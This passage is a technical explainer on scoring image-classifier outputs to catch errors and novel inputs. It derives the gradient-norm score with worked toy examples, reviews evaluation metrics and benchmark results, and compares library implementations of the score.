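# Gradient-norm and kernel-PCA reconstruction-error scores for detecting errors and novel inputs in image classifiers

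## What the two scores are meant to catch, and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and has no built-in way to abstain. A network that learned only airplanes, cats and trucks will assign a photograph of a dog to one of those three classes, often with a probability close to 1. Researchers have proposed many scores that a user can compute from a trained network, without retraining it, to identify answers that should be checked. The gradient-norm score is the size of a gradient at the network's last layer. Reconstruction error is the distance between the network's internal description of an image and the region that training images occupy, usually after a non-linear mapping of that description (kernel principal component analysis, or kernel PCA). Both methods give one number per image, and the user must decide which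 values are bad enough to act on.

### A three-class classifier in numbers

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a benchmark of 22 such scores, splits the network into two parts. An encoder turns the image into a feature vector h of D numbers. A linear head then computes the logits z = Wh + b, one raw score for each of the C classes, where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of feature vectors at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

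This example uses invented numbers, with three features, three classes and b = 0. The weight rows are (2, −1, −1) for cat, (−1, 2, −1) for airplane and (−1, −1, 2) for truck. The feature vectors of typical training images are (2, 0, 0) for a cat, (0, 2, 0) for an airplane and (0, 0, 2) for a truck. The cat image's logits are 4, −2 and −2. Their exponentials are 54.60, 0.14 and 0.14, so the probability of "cat" is 54.60 / 54.87, or 0.995. Cat and airplane tie for the highest logit wherever the first two features are equal and the third is smaller.

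No real network is this tidy, but trained classifiers do drift towards such a layout, a tendency that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of networks on seven image datasets, well past the point where training error vanished, and tracked the geometry of the features. The features within each class converge towards the class mean. The class means, after subtracting the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. The head's weight rows line up with those centred means. The example has all three properties. The cat mean minus the overall mean is (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), which is two thirds of the cat's weight row, and any two rows are 120° apart. (In general the cosine of the angle is −1/(C−1), so with 100 classes the rows are just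 over 90° apart.) In this limit the head picks the class with the nearest mean. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a paper on language models, lists the preconditions for collapse: at most one more class than feature dimensions, equal numbers of examples per class, and training beyond zero error. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that collapse often appears on the training set but not on the test set, and the vision transformers they fine-tuned had collapsed much less than their convolutional networks.

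### Errors and novel inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, distinguished two tasks that people easily confuse. One is to catch errors, meaning wrong predictions on inputs that belong to a trained class. The other is to catch novel inputs, which come from outside the training distribution and usually belong to no trained class. Three more images, added to the typical cat, show why a score that is good at one task may fail at the other.

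| Image | Feature vector | Logits (cat, airplane, truck) | Prediction | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 0, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | cat, 0.995 | 1.41 |
| Airplane on a runway | (0, 0.9, 1.1) | −2, 0.7, 1.3 | truck, 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Dog | (1.9, 0.1, 0) | 3.7, −1.7, −2 | cat, 0.992 | 1.27 |
| Fabric pattern | (4, 2, 2) | 4, −2, −2 | cat, 0.995 | 1.41 |

The airplane is an error. Training pushed airplanes to one side of the boundary and trucks to the other, so an airplane on the wrong side usually has mixed evidence and lies close to the boundary. This one's probability of 0.63 is low enough to flag it as a likely error. Some errors, however, have high confidence. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) examined the most confident errors of two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs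 in ten classes, and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

By contrast, no training step determined where dogs should go, and dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from trucks and airplanes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck images of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of distance from the class means that accounts for the spread of the features, scored 0.537 at separating dogs from familiar images, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

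The classifier fails differently on the fabric pattern, whose features are those of the typical cat with 2 added to each. Each row of the head's weights sums to zero, so the additions cancel and the logits are identical to the cat's. No score that uses only logits can tell the two apart. Their feature vectors do differ, since cats, airplanes and trucks all lie on the plane where the three features sum to 2, and the fabric lies 3.46 away from it. The dog also lies on the plane, so distance from the plane cannot detect it.

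Confidence does not fall with distance from the training data either. Doubling the cat's feature vector to (4, 0, 0) changes the logits to 8, −4 and −4 and gives a probability of 0.99999. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from piecewise-linear units almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. The result concerns inputs arbitrarily far away, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Still, when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%.

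A network can also have good reason to be uncertain about a familiar image. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class dataset, show objects from several classes, so it is sensible for a network to spread its probability over those classes. When Li and colleagues compared such images with novel ones, scores based on the logits separated the two groups with a value of only about 0.6 on the same scale. They conclude that this whole approach to detecting novel images is misspecified, because uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label is right.

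Their best evidence supports a narrower claim. They trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and novel images together, an option no real detector has, and on hard sets it still confused some of them. A non-linear classifier might separate a few of those. But some novel inputs, like the dog above, probably can't be detected by any score that a user can compute from the features. This limits both scores, though they can still be useful for detecting other inputs.

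### The two scores and their baselines

The gradient-norm score measures how steeply a divergence changes with the last-layer weights. This divergence is a measure of the mismatch between a uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's prediction. Users treat a large gradient as a sign of a familiar input, since confident predictions and large features both increase it.

For reconstruction error, the user fits a subspace, such as the plane in the example, to the training features, measures how far a new feature vector lies from that subspace, and treats a large distance as suspicious.

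Anyone who computes either score should also compute two others that take less compute. One is maximum softmax probability, the probability of the predicted class, shown in the "Prediction" column above. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline for detecting both errors and novel inputs. They report in a footnote that the divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution gave results highly correlated with those of maximum softmax probability. The gradient-norm score begins with nearly the same divergence, so anything it adds must come mostly from another source, and the size of the features is the obvious candidate.

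Computing this baseline in 32-bit arithmetic can make it look worse than it is. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed that this rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, moving the logits to 64 bits raised the chance that a correct prediction outranks an error from 86% to 95%. If a new score beats a 32-bit baseline by a few points, rounding may explain the difference.

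The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Negative energy is log Σ exp(z_j), and higher values again mean more familiar inputs. Adding 5 to every logit raises the negative energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compare a real CIFAR-10 image with a novel photograph of a house number. The top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. In the three-class example, the negative energy is 4.00 for the typical cat, 1.76 for the airplane and 3.71 for the dog. It is also 4.00 for the fabric pattern, because energy, like softmax, depends only on the logits.

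### Setting a threshold, and what the flags are worth

The user turns a score into a detector by picking a threshold, which requires no novel inputs. For example, the user can run 1,000 held-out familiar images through the network and sort them by score. For the gradient norm, the threshold goes just above the 50 lowest scores, so the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs regardless of which novel inputs appear later. For reconstruction error, where high values signal novelty, the threshold goes just below the 50 highest. The images should not come from the training set, because their features sit closer to their class means than the features of new images will.

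FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar at this threshold, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means familiar. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 over six novel datasets of 51% for maximum softmax probability and 33% for energy. Detection is harder on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues tested 14 networks and found an average above 60% for scores based on the logits, including energy.

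The chance that a flag is right depends on how common novel inputs are, so none of these figures gives it. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them novel, and the detector has an FPR95 of 50%. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and catches 50 of the novel ones, so about 9% of its 545 flags are right. If 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 250 false alarms and 2,500 correct flags, and 91% of its flags would be right. With only 100 novel inputs, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms while catching all 100, so only 17% of its flags would be right. A looser threshold would increase that share by rejecting fewer familiar inputs, but it would also miss more novel ones.

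Benchmarks tend to resemble the favourable case, where many inputs are novel. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, two-thirds of the inputs were novel.

### Scoring a ranked list

Other measures depend on the whole ranking rather than a single threshold. Here are ten predictions, two of them wrong, ordered by score from most to least trusted. Each row's coverage is the fraction of predictions the user accepts when the threshold is just below that row.

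| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Errors as share of accepted | Errors as share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 10–40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 9 | right | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The eight right and two wrong predictions form 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The error at rank 5 has four right predictions above it and the error at rank 10 has all eight, so AUROC is 12/16, or 75%. If the two marked entries were novel inputs and the other eight familiar ones, the same count would give the AUROC for novelty detection. FPR95 would then be 50%, because a threshold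 that accepts at least 95% of eight familiar inputs has to accept all eight, and it would also accept one of the two novel inputs, the one at rank 5.

The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on one point of the ranking and AUROC on all of it. On photographs of textures, Liu and colleagues found that the energy score had a better FPR95 than maximum softmax probability (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (85% against 89%). Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, changes with the base rate.

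AUROC also ignores how many errors the classifier makes. The risk-coverage curve accounts for this by plotting selective risk, the fourth column of the table, against coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of that column over all ten thresholds, which is 0.095 here. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the expected quality of the detector for a user who picks the coverage at random.

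Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives disproportionate weight to confident errors. With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.01. They propose AUGRC instead, which averages the generalized risk in the fifth column, so the same two errors add 0.10 and 0.01. In general, an error at rank t among N predictions adds (N − t + 1)/N². (Their appendix prints N − t − 1, but direct summation gives N − t + 1.) The two errors in the list above add 0.06 and 0.01, for an AUGRC of 0.07.

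They also derive a closed form from the classifier's accuracy, acc, and the AUROC for errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

With an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.75, this comes to 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. This differs from the hand count by 0.01 because the list is short; the difference equals (1 − acc)/2N and vanishes as N grows. AUGRC runs from 0 to ½, with lower values being better, and papers often multiply it by 1,000. When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three of 13 scores changed on five of six datasets.

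The second term of the formula sets the minimum AUGRC, even for a perfect ranking. If novel inputs count as failures and make up half the test, that minimum is at least 0.125. AUGRC values are therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same mixture of inputs, but rarely across different mixtures.

### Whether to judge all failures together

Jaeger and colleagues argue that detecting errors and detecting novel inputs should never have become separate fields of research. Most papers on either problem state the same purpose, to stop a classifier from failing silently, but test only some of the conditions in which it could fail. Work on errors mostly uses images like the training images, while work on novel inputs tests only new classes and leaves out blurred images and unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes. Novelty tests also reward a score for detecting unfamiliar images rather than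 wrong predictions. If a classifier that tells apes from bears correctly labels an ape of an untrained species, a novelty test may still count the image as one to reject, while counting a mislabeled ape of a trained species as one to keep. Jaeger and colleagues propose judging a score only by whether the predictions it accepts are wrong, over the full range of conditions. When they did so, no published method they tested beat maximum softmax probability in every condition, though some did better on entirely new kinds of image.

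This seems right for a user who only wants to know which answers to distrust. It is less obviously right when the two kinds of failure call for different responses. For example, a doubtful scan needs a second reader, while a scan of the wrong organ has to be redone. A pooled figure also depends on the mixture of failures the tester chose. Jaeger and colleagues make one exception to pooling. When they measure how well a score catches new classes, they remove errors on familiar classes from the test, so that the score's handling of those errors doesn't affect the result.

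Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, whose benchmark includes both the gradient-norm score and reconstruction error, follow that exception throughout. They rank correct against incorrect predictions on familiar images in one test, and novel inputs against correctly classified familiar images in another. A threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified familiar inputs in the novelty test will usually accept a slightly smaller share of familiar inputs in use, because those also include misclassified ones.

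## Computing the gradient-norm score

A gradient measures, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training computes a gradient for each batch of images. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed computing it on the trained network instead, for one test image at a time, and using only its size as a score, which they named GradNorm. Computing the score doesn't change the weights or require a label for the image. They hypothesized that the gradient is larger for familiar inputs than for novel ones.

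### From a divergence to a product of two sums

A gradient needs some quantity to differentiate. GradNorm uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C, and the softmax output p:

KL(u‖p) = Σ (1/C) · log( (1/C) / p_c ) = −log C − (1/C) Σ log p_c

This is zero when all classes have the same probability and grows as the prediction becomes less even. Because log p_c = z_c − log Σ exp(z_j), the divergence can also be written in terms of the logits:

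KL(u‖p) = log Σ exp(z_j) − (mean logit) − log C

The first term is the negative energy from the previous section, so the divergence is the negative energy minus both the mean logit and a constant.

The next step is to differentiate with respect to a single logit z_c. The derivative of log Σ exp(z_j) is p_c, and the mean logit contributes −1/C, so

∂KL/∂z_c = p_c − 1/C

The derivative is positive for classes with probability above 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and negative for the rest. The derivatives sum to zero over all classes.

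The weights come last. Since z_c = Σ W_ci h_i + b_c, the weight W_ci affects only logit c, and does so at the rate h_i. By the chain rule,

∂KL/∂W_ci = (p_c − 1/C) · h_i

The full gradient is a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, and every entry is the product of a class number and a feature number. Such a matrix is an outer product. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, splits into two factors:

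S = (Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|)

The first factor, the feature term, measures how large the features are. The second, the output term, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Huang and colleagues include a factor of C in the output term and divide by C outside it, which gives the same score.

The last-layer score needs no backpropagation, because an ordinary forward pass already produces h and p. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the gradient has over two million entries, but the formula needs only 3,048 absolute values and one multiplication. Huang and colleagues derive this factorization but still describe the method as backpropagation through the last layer, and several software libraries compute it that way.

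Because the softmax probabilities' deviations from 1/C sum to zero, the output term equals twice the total amount by which class probabilities exceed 1/C. If only the predicted class is above 1/C, the output term is 2(p_max − 1/C), where p_max is the maximum softmax probability. Among such inputs, any difference between the score's ranking and the ranking by maximum softmax probability comes from the feature term.

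### Two inputs worked by hand

The example network has three features and four classes, so 1/C is 0.25. The first input has h = (2, 0, 1) and p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its gradient is as follows.

| Class | p_c − 0.25 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
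| 4 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

The rows add up to 2.7. The formula gives the same number without building the matrix. The feature term is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the output term is 0.45 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.9, so their product is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

The second input has h = (1, 0, 0.5) and p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its feature term is 1.5 and its output term is 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.3, so its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The first input's score is six times as high because its larger features contribute a factor of two and its more confident prediction contributes a factor of three.

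The feature term can also make detection worse. In the three-class example of the previous section, the fabric pattern had the same logits as the typical cat, so both have an output term of 1.32. The cat's features sum to 2 and the fabric's to 8, so their scores are 2.65 and 10.59, and the fabric is treated as far more familiar than the cat. The gradient-norm score can separate inputs that energy and softmax cannot, but the formula does not guarantee that the novel input gets the lower score.

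Rounding to 32 bits creates ties in both maximum softmax probability and the output term. Multiplying the output term by the feature term breaks its ties, so a comparison in 32-bit precision can make the gradient norm look better than it is.

### The original ImageNet results

Huang and colleagues tested the score on a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer convolutional network that its developers at Google had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used four sets of novel images, none from an ImageNet class: 10,000 photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and 5,640 images of textures. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

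| Novel inputs | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 64.91 | 96.34 | 50.03 |
| SUN | 65.33 | 88.43 | 46.48 |
| Places | 73.02 | 89.75 | 60.86 |
| Textures | 80.87 | 52.23 | 61.42 |
| Average | 71.03 | 81.69 | 54.70 |

Energy was the best baseline, and the gradient norm beat it by 16 points on average. Maximum softmax probability averaged 76.96%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on textures and much worse on everything else.

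On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, the average FPR95 was 41.00% for the gradient norm and 51.29% for energy. AUROC improved much less, from 87.30% to 88.07%, and it fell on Places. Most of the gain on this network was near the 95% threshold, not over the whole ranking.

These were strong results in 2021 for a score that requires no fitting, but the detector still accepted more than half of the novel images on the first network.

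### The choices behind the score

A gradient norm could use other layers, another target, another norm or another temperature. Huang and colleagues chose these settings in advance, leaving the user none to tune. They tried most of the alternatives on the ResNetv2-101 and reported the results on the same four sets of novel images as the headline figure, so their final choices may be partly fitted to those images.

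**Layer.** Gradients at the last layer's weights gave an average FPR95 of 54.70%, compared with 69.35% for gradients at all parameters and 73.52% for those from the first of the network's four blocks of layers. The last layer holds a small fraction of the network's parameters, so the other layers' gradients probably outweigh its contribution when all are summed. Conveniently, the last layer is also the only one where the short formula applies.

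Training compares the prediction with a one-hot target, which puts all probability on a single class. Without a label, a user could build this target from the predicted class. The derivative at each logit is then p_c − 1 for the predicted class and p_c for the others, and the output term becomes 2(1 − p_max). This is small for confident predictions, so a *low* value would indicate a familiar input. On SUN, FPR95 was 48 points worse with this target than with the uniform one.

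The two worked inputs suggest why. With the one-hot target, their output terms are 0.6 and 1.2 and their feature terms are still 3 and 1.5, so both score 1.8. Confidence now lowers the score while large features raise it, so the two effects cancel if familiar inputs have both. With the uniform target, both raise the score.

Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, raised the average FPR95 to 76.83%. Using the L∞ norm instead, which keeps only the largest entry, raised it to 83.56%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works better because it treats all entries equally, while higher norms emphasize the large ones.

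The factorization holds for each of these norms, so we can compare their output terms directly. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes splits its prediction evenly among ten of them. The L1 output term is 1.98, compared with 1.998 for a fully confident prediction, while the L2 output term drops from 1.00 to 0.31. An ImageNet photograph of several objects can easily produce such a split, and its L2 score would be much lower as a result.

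The L1 norm was not best on every dataset. Using an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1 lowered FPR95 on textures from 61% to 33%, although it made the average over all four datasets about a point worse. The large improvement on textures is a reason not to treat the choice of L1 as settled.

**Temperature.** Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the predicted probabilities more even when T is above 1 and sharper when it is below 1. The average FPR95 was nearly the same at T = 1 (54.70%) and T = 2 (55.19%), though T = 2 was better on both sets of scenes. The average was worse at lower and higher temperatures, reaching 66.97% at T = 0.5 and 70.87% at T = 1,024.

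At low temperatures nearly every prediction becomes one-hot, so the output term is almost constant and the feature term alone determines how inputs are ranked. At high temperatures the output term shrinks towards zero, as Huang and colleagues point out, but shrinkage alone can't change a ranking. When T is large, p_c − 1/C is close to (z_c − mean logit)/(CT), so the score ranks inputs by the feature term times the spread of the logits. That ranking no longer depends on T, which explains why the results hardly change between T = 64 and T = 1,024.

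**Network width.** The last comparison varied the network and kept the same recipe. Tripling the width of a ResNetv2-101 raised its average FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%, and tripling the width of a 50-layer network raised it from 56.91% to 61.74%. (The paper's main results give 54.70% for the standard-width ResNetv2-101, and the difference is not explained.) Huang and colleagues conclude that the score suits networks of moderate size. The comparison covers five networks and gives no figures for the other scores on the wider ones, so it is hard to tell whether width hurts the gradient norm in particular or detection in general.

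### Earlier gradient detectors

Lee and AlRegib had already used gradients to measure uncertainty in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020). They backpropagated from a "confounding label", a target of one for every class, and collected the squared L2 norm of the gradient at each layer. They then trained a small classifier on these norms to tell familiar inputs from novel ones, instead of using the norms themselves as a score. Training this classifier requires examples of novel inputs.

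Huang and colleagues reproduced this method on ImageNet, using random noise in place of real novel images. Its average FPR95 was 70.15%, against 54.70% for GradNorm, though it did better on textures, with 43% against 61%. Noise is a poor substitute for photographs of scenes or animals, so these results reflect how the older method performs without suitable training examples more than how well it can perform.

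GraN, another detector from the same period, has a similar name, but a large gradient has the opposite meaning and suggests that the prediction is wrong. *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2022) describes the procedure. The detector blurs the image slightly, computes the loss of the blurred image against the class that the network predicted for the original, and takes the L1 norm of the gradient at each layer. A logistic regression turns these norms into a probability that the prediction is wrong. Because the target is one-hot, the gradient is large when the network has little confidence in its prediction or predicts a different class for the blurred image.

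Unlike GradNorm's developers, Lust and Condurache also tested their detector on errors. In one test, it had to separate misclassified from correctly classified images in the ordinary test set. In others, they added sensor noise until the network misclassified half of the images, and the detector had to find that half. They report better results than the Mahalanobis distance on noisy images, and about equal results on novel inputs (an average AUROC of 98.67% against 98.42%). The detectors were trained on examples of the same kind of failure they were tested on, so these figures are of little use for predicting how a gradient norm would perform on failures for which no examples have been collected.

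### What the software computes

A detector called GradNorm may not compute the 2021 score. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm* cites Lee and AlRegib's paper. The class uses their target of ones, sums the squared L2 norms over all network parameters by default, and treats a high total as a sign of a novel input. It leaves out the trained classifier. The documentation now includes a warning, absent from an older version of the page, that AUROC tends to be about 0.5 when the familiar and novel datasets are of similar complexity.

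The documentation adds that OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark toolkit, takes only the gradients of the final head, and that users can get "something similar" by restricting the parameters. That advice needs care, because the detector ranks inputs in the opposite order from a 2021-style score. In the code, the loss against a target of ones is −Σ log p_c, which is C times the KL divergence plus a constant. At the head's weights, the detector therefore computes the square of the L2 version of GradNorm, multiplied by C². The L2 version had an AUROC of 79% in Huang and colleagues' ablation, which would fall to 21% with the ranking reversed.

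The 2021 score has its own class, which pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* labels as AI-coded. It uses the L1 norm and flips the sign so that high values again mean novel inputs. It also uses all parameters by default, the setting that worsened FPR95 by 15 points on ImageNet. pytorch-ood's *GradNormKL* example shows how to restrict it to the last layer. The example's filter includes that layer's biases as well as its weights, which amounts to adding 1 to the feature term and rarely matters.

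The loss also differs, though less visibly. The code uses binary cross-entropy, which adds terms involving log(1 − p_c) that are absent from the KL divergence, so the derivative at the logits differs from the p_c − 1/C given in the documentation. The detectors library uses the right loss for the last layer but doesn't divide it by C, the number of classes, so every score is C times larger and the ranking is unchanged.

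Applying each piece of code to the weights of the last layer, for the two inputs worked above, gives these values.

| Computation | First input | Second input | Higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the 2021 score | 2.7 | 0.45 | familiar |
| detectors | 10.8 | 1.8 | familiar |
| pytorch-ood, GradNormKL | −4.8 | −0.675 | novel |
| pytorch-ood, GradNorm | 21.6 | 0.6 | novel |

The first three rank the first input as more familiar, and the fourth reverses the order. Even GradNormKL can rank other inputs differently from the formula. For example, an input with the second prediction and a feature term of 9.5 would score 2.85 by the formula, just above the first input, but −4.28 by GradNormKL, which would rank it as more novel than the first.

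The safest course is to compute the score directly rather than use the detectors. For a batch of feature vectors `h` and probabilities `p` over `C` classes, this takes one line of PyTorch: `h.abs().sum(1) * (p - 1/C).abs().sum(1)`. The vector `h` has to be exactly what enters the last linear layer. The two worked inputs are convenient for testing any implementation. A threshold from one library should never be used with another.

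### Where the score stands in 2026

The gradient norm has performed much worse in later tests on ImageNet. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors from OpenOOD to 56 ResNet-50 networks. All the networks had learned the same ImageNet classes, but with different training recipes: the original one, stronger image augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning and several modern recipes that raise accuracy. The novel inputs came from eight datasets.

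Krumpl and colleagues count GradNorm among the weaker detectors. It performed at or near its best on the network trained with the original recipe, as did several stronger detectors. Krumpl and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-specialization to the features of conventionally trained networks, on which researchers developed these methods. The interaction between training recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone.

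GradNorm seems particularly vulnerable to this problem. According to Krumpl and colleagues, aggressive training recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of several images, compress the features, make them sparser, and narrow the range of the highest logits. Compressed features reduce the contrast in the feature term, and a narrower range of logits probably reduces it in the output term. They recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained this way.

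Krumpl and colleagues tuned the other detectors' settings, where they had any, on a validation set that included novel inputs. This gave those detectors an advantage over GradNorm, which has no settings to tune. But tuning can't explain why GradNorm does worse than maximum softmax probability on some networks. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, re-ran GradNorm on several ImageNet classifiers. On one of them, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 90.60% and an AUROC of 54.81%, where random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. Maximum softmax probability had 67.13% and 82.48% on the same network. Energy also did worse than maximum softmax probability there, with 80.50% and 75.60%, so the problem was not limited to gradient-based scores.

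Newer comparisons often omit GradNorm. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, but did not include GradNorm. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the eight classifiers, although the method had done poorly in 2021. The lowest FPR95 on these images was 64.4%, so no detector did well. GradNorm's omission suggests that few researchers now consider it a method to beat, though it isn't evidence that GradNorm would have done worse.

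Work on gradients has moved from their size to their direction. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) computes the average gradient of each class, fits a subspace to these averages and measures what fraction of a new input's gradient lies in that subspace. It divides by the gradient's length, which removes the quantity that GradNorm measures. The paper compares GradPCA with three other gradient-based detectors, but not with GradNorm.

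Once h and p are available, computing the gradient norm takes almost no extra computation, and on a conventionally trained convolutional network it may provide information that energy and maximum softmax probability do not. For other networks, the 2026 results give little reason to rely on it without first testing it on the kinds of novel images the classifier is likely to receive.

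## What a large gradient norm says about the decision boundary

As the previous section showed, the gradient-norm score at the last layer is the feature term, ‖h‖₁, times the output term. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, recognized the output term as a standard statistical quantity. It is twice the total variation distance (TV) between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u, where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. At temperature 1, the score is therefore

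S = 2 · ‖h‖₁ · TV(p, u)

Since the output term is also twice the total amount by which class probabilities exceed 1/C, TV is simply that amount. If k classes have a probability above 1/C and together hold a probability of P, then

TV(p, u) = P − k/C

This depends on how many classes have probabilities above 1/C and on their combined probability, but not on each class's share of it. Yet those shares determine how close an input is to the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary between classes a and b is |log(p_a/p_b)| divided by the length of w_a − w_b, the difference between their weight rows.

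### Why two-class ties keep a high score

This section derives its argument from these formulas, then presents the published evidence. The table compares five predictions over ten classes. Its last two columns give the output terms for the L2 norm and for the one-hot target.

| Prediction | Maximum softmax probability | TV | L2 output term | One-hot output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class certain | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
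| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| All ten equal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

As a prediction moves from certainty to an exact two-class tie, maximum softmax probability falls from 1 to 0.5, while TV falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. TV reaches 0.8 when the two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then stays constant until they tie at the decision boundary.

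TV alone ranks an exact tie above a prediction that gives one class 0.85 and spreads the rest evenly (TV 0.75). In the full score, an input on the boundary matches a fully certain prediction if its feature term is just 12.5% larger.

The feature term does little to correct this. In many convolutional networks, including ResNets, the features are averages of non-negative outputs, so the L1 norm of the midpoint between two class means is the average of the two means' L1 norms. In the three-class example, the cat mean (2, 0, 0) and the airplane mean (0, 2, 0) both have an L1 norm of 2, and so does their midpoint (1, 1, 0), which lies on the boundary.

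The problem is milder with very few classes. The misclassified airplane on the runway has a TV of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for the typical cat. Their scores are 1.24 and 2.65, so a threshold could catch the airplane. A tie halves TV with three classes, reduces it by a ninth with ten, and reduces it by even less with more classes.

A large gradient norm therefore indicates large features and a prediction concentrated on a few classes, but not that the input is far from a decision boundary. Using the score to detect novel inputs assumes that these inputs have small features or predictions spread over many classes. A novel image with large features and a confident prediction is mistaken for a familiar one, which is one form of the misspecification that Li and colleagues criticize.

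The derivation predicts that the gradient norm will detect errors less well than maximum softmax probability, since many errors lie near two-class ties. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark results are consistent with this. On both a convolutional network and fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores for detecting errors were simple functions of the softmax probabilities, such as the maximum. On the transformers, the gradient norm was among the leading scores in only one setting, where the novel inputs were very unlike the training images.

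That result ranks complete scores, so it can't show whether the output term or the feature term is responsible. A user with labeled held-out images can find out by comparing the error-detection AUROC of maximum softmax probability, TV and the full score. This requires no novel images.

### Norms and targets that react more to ties

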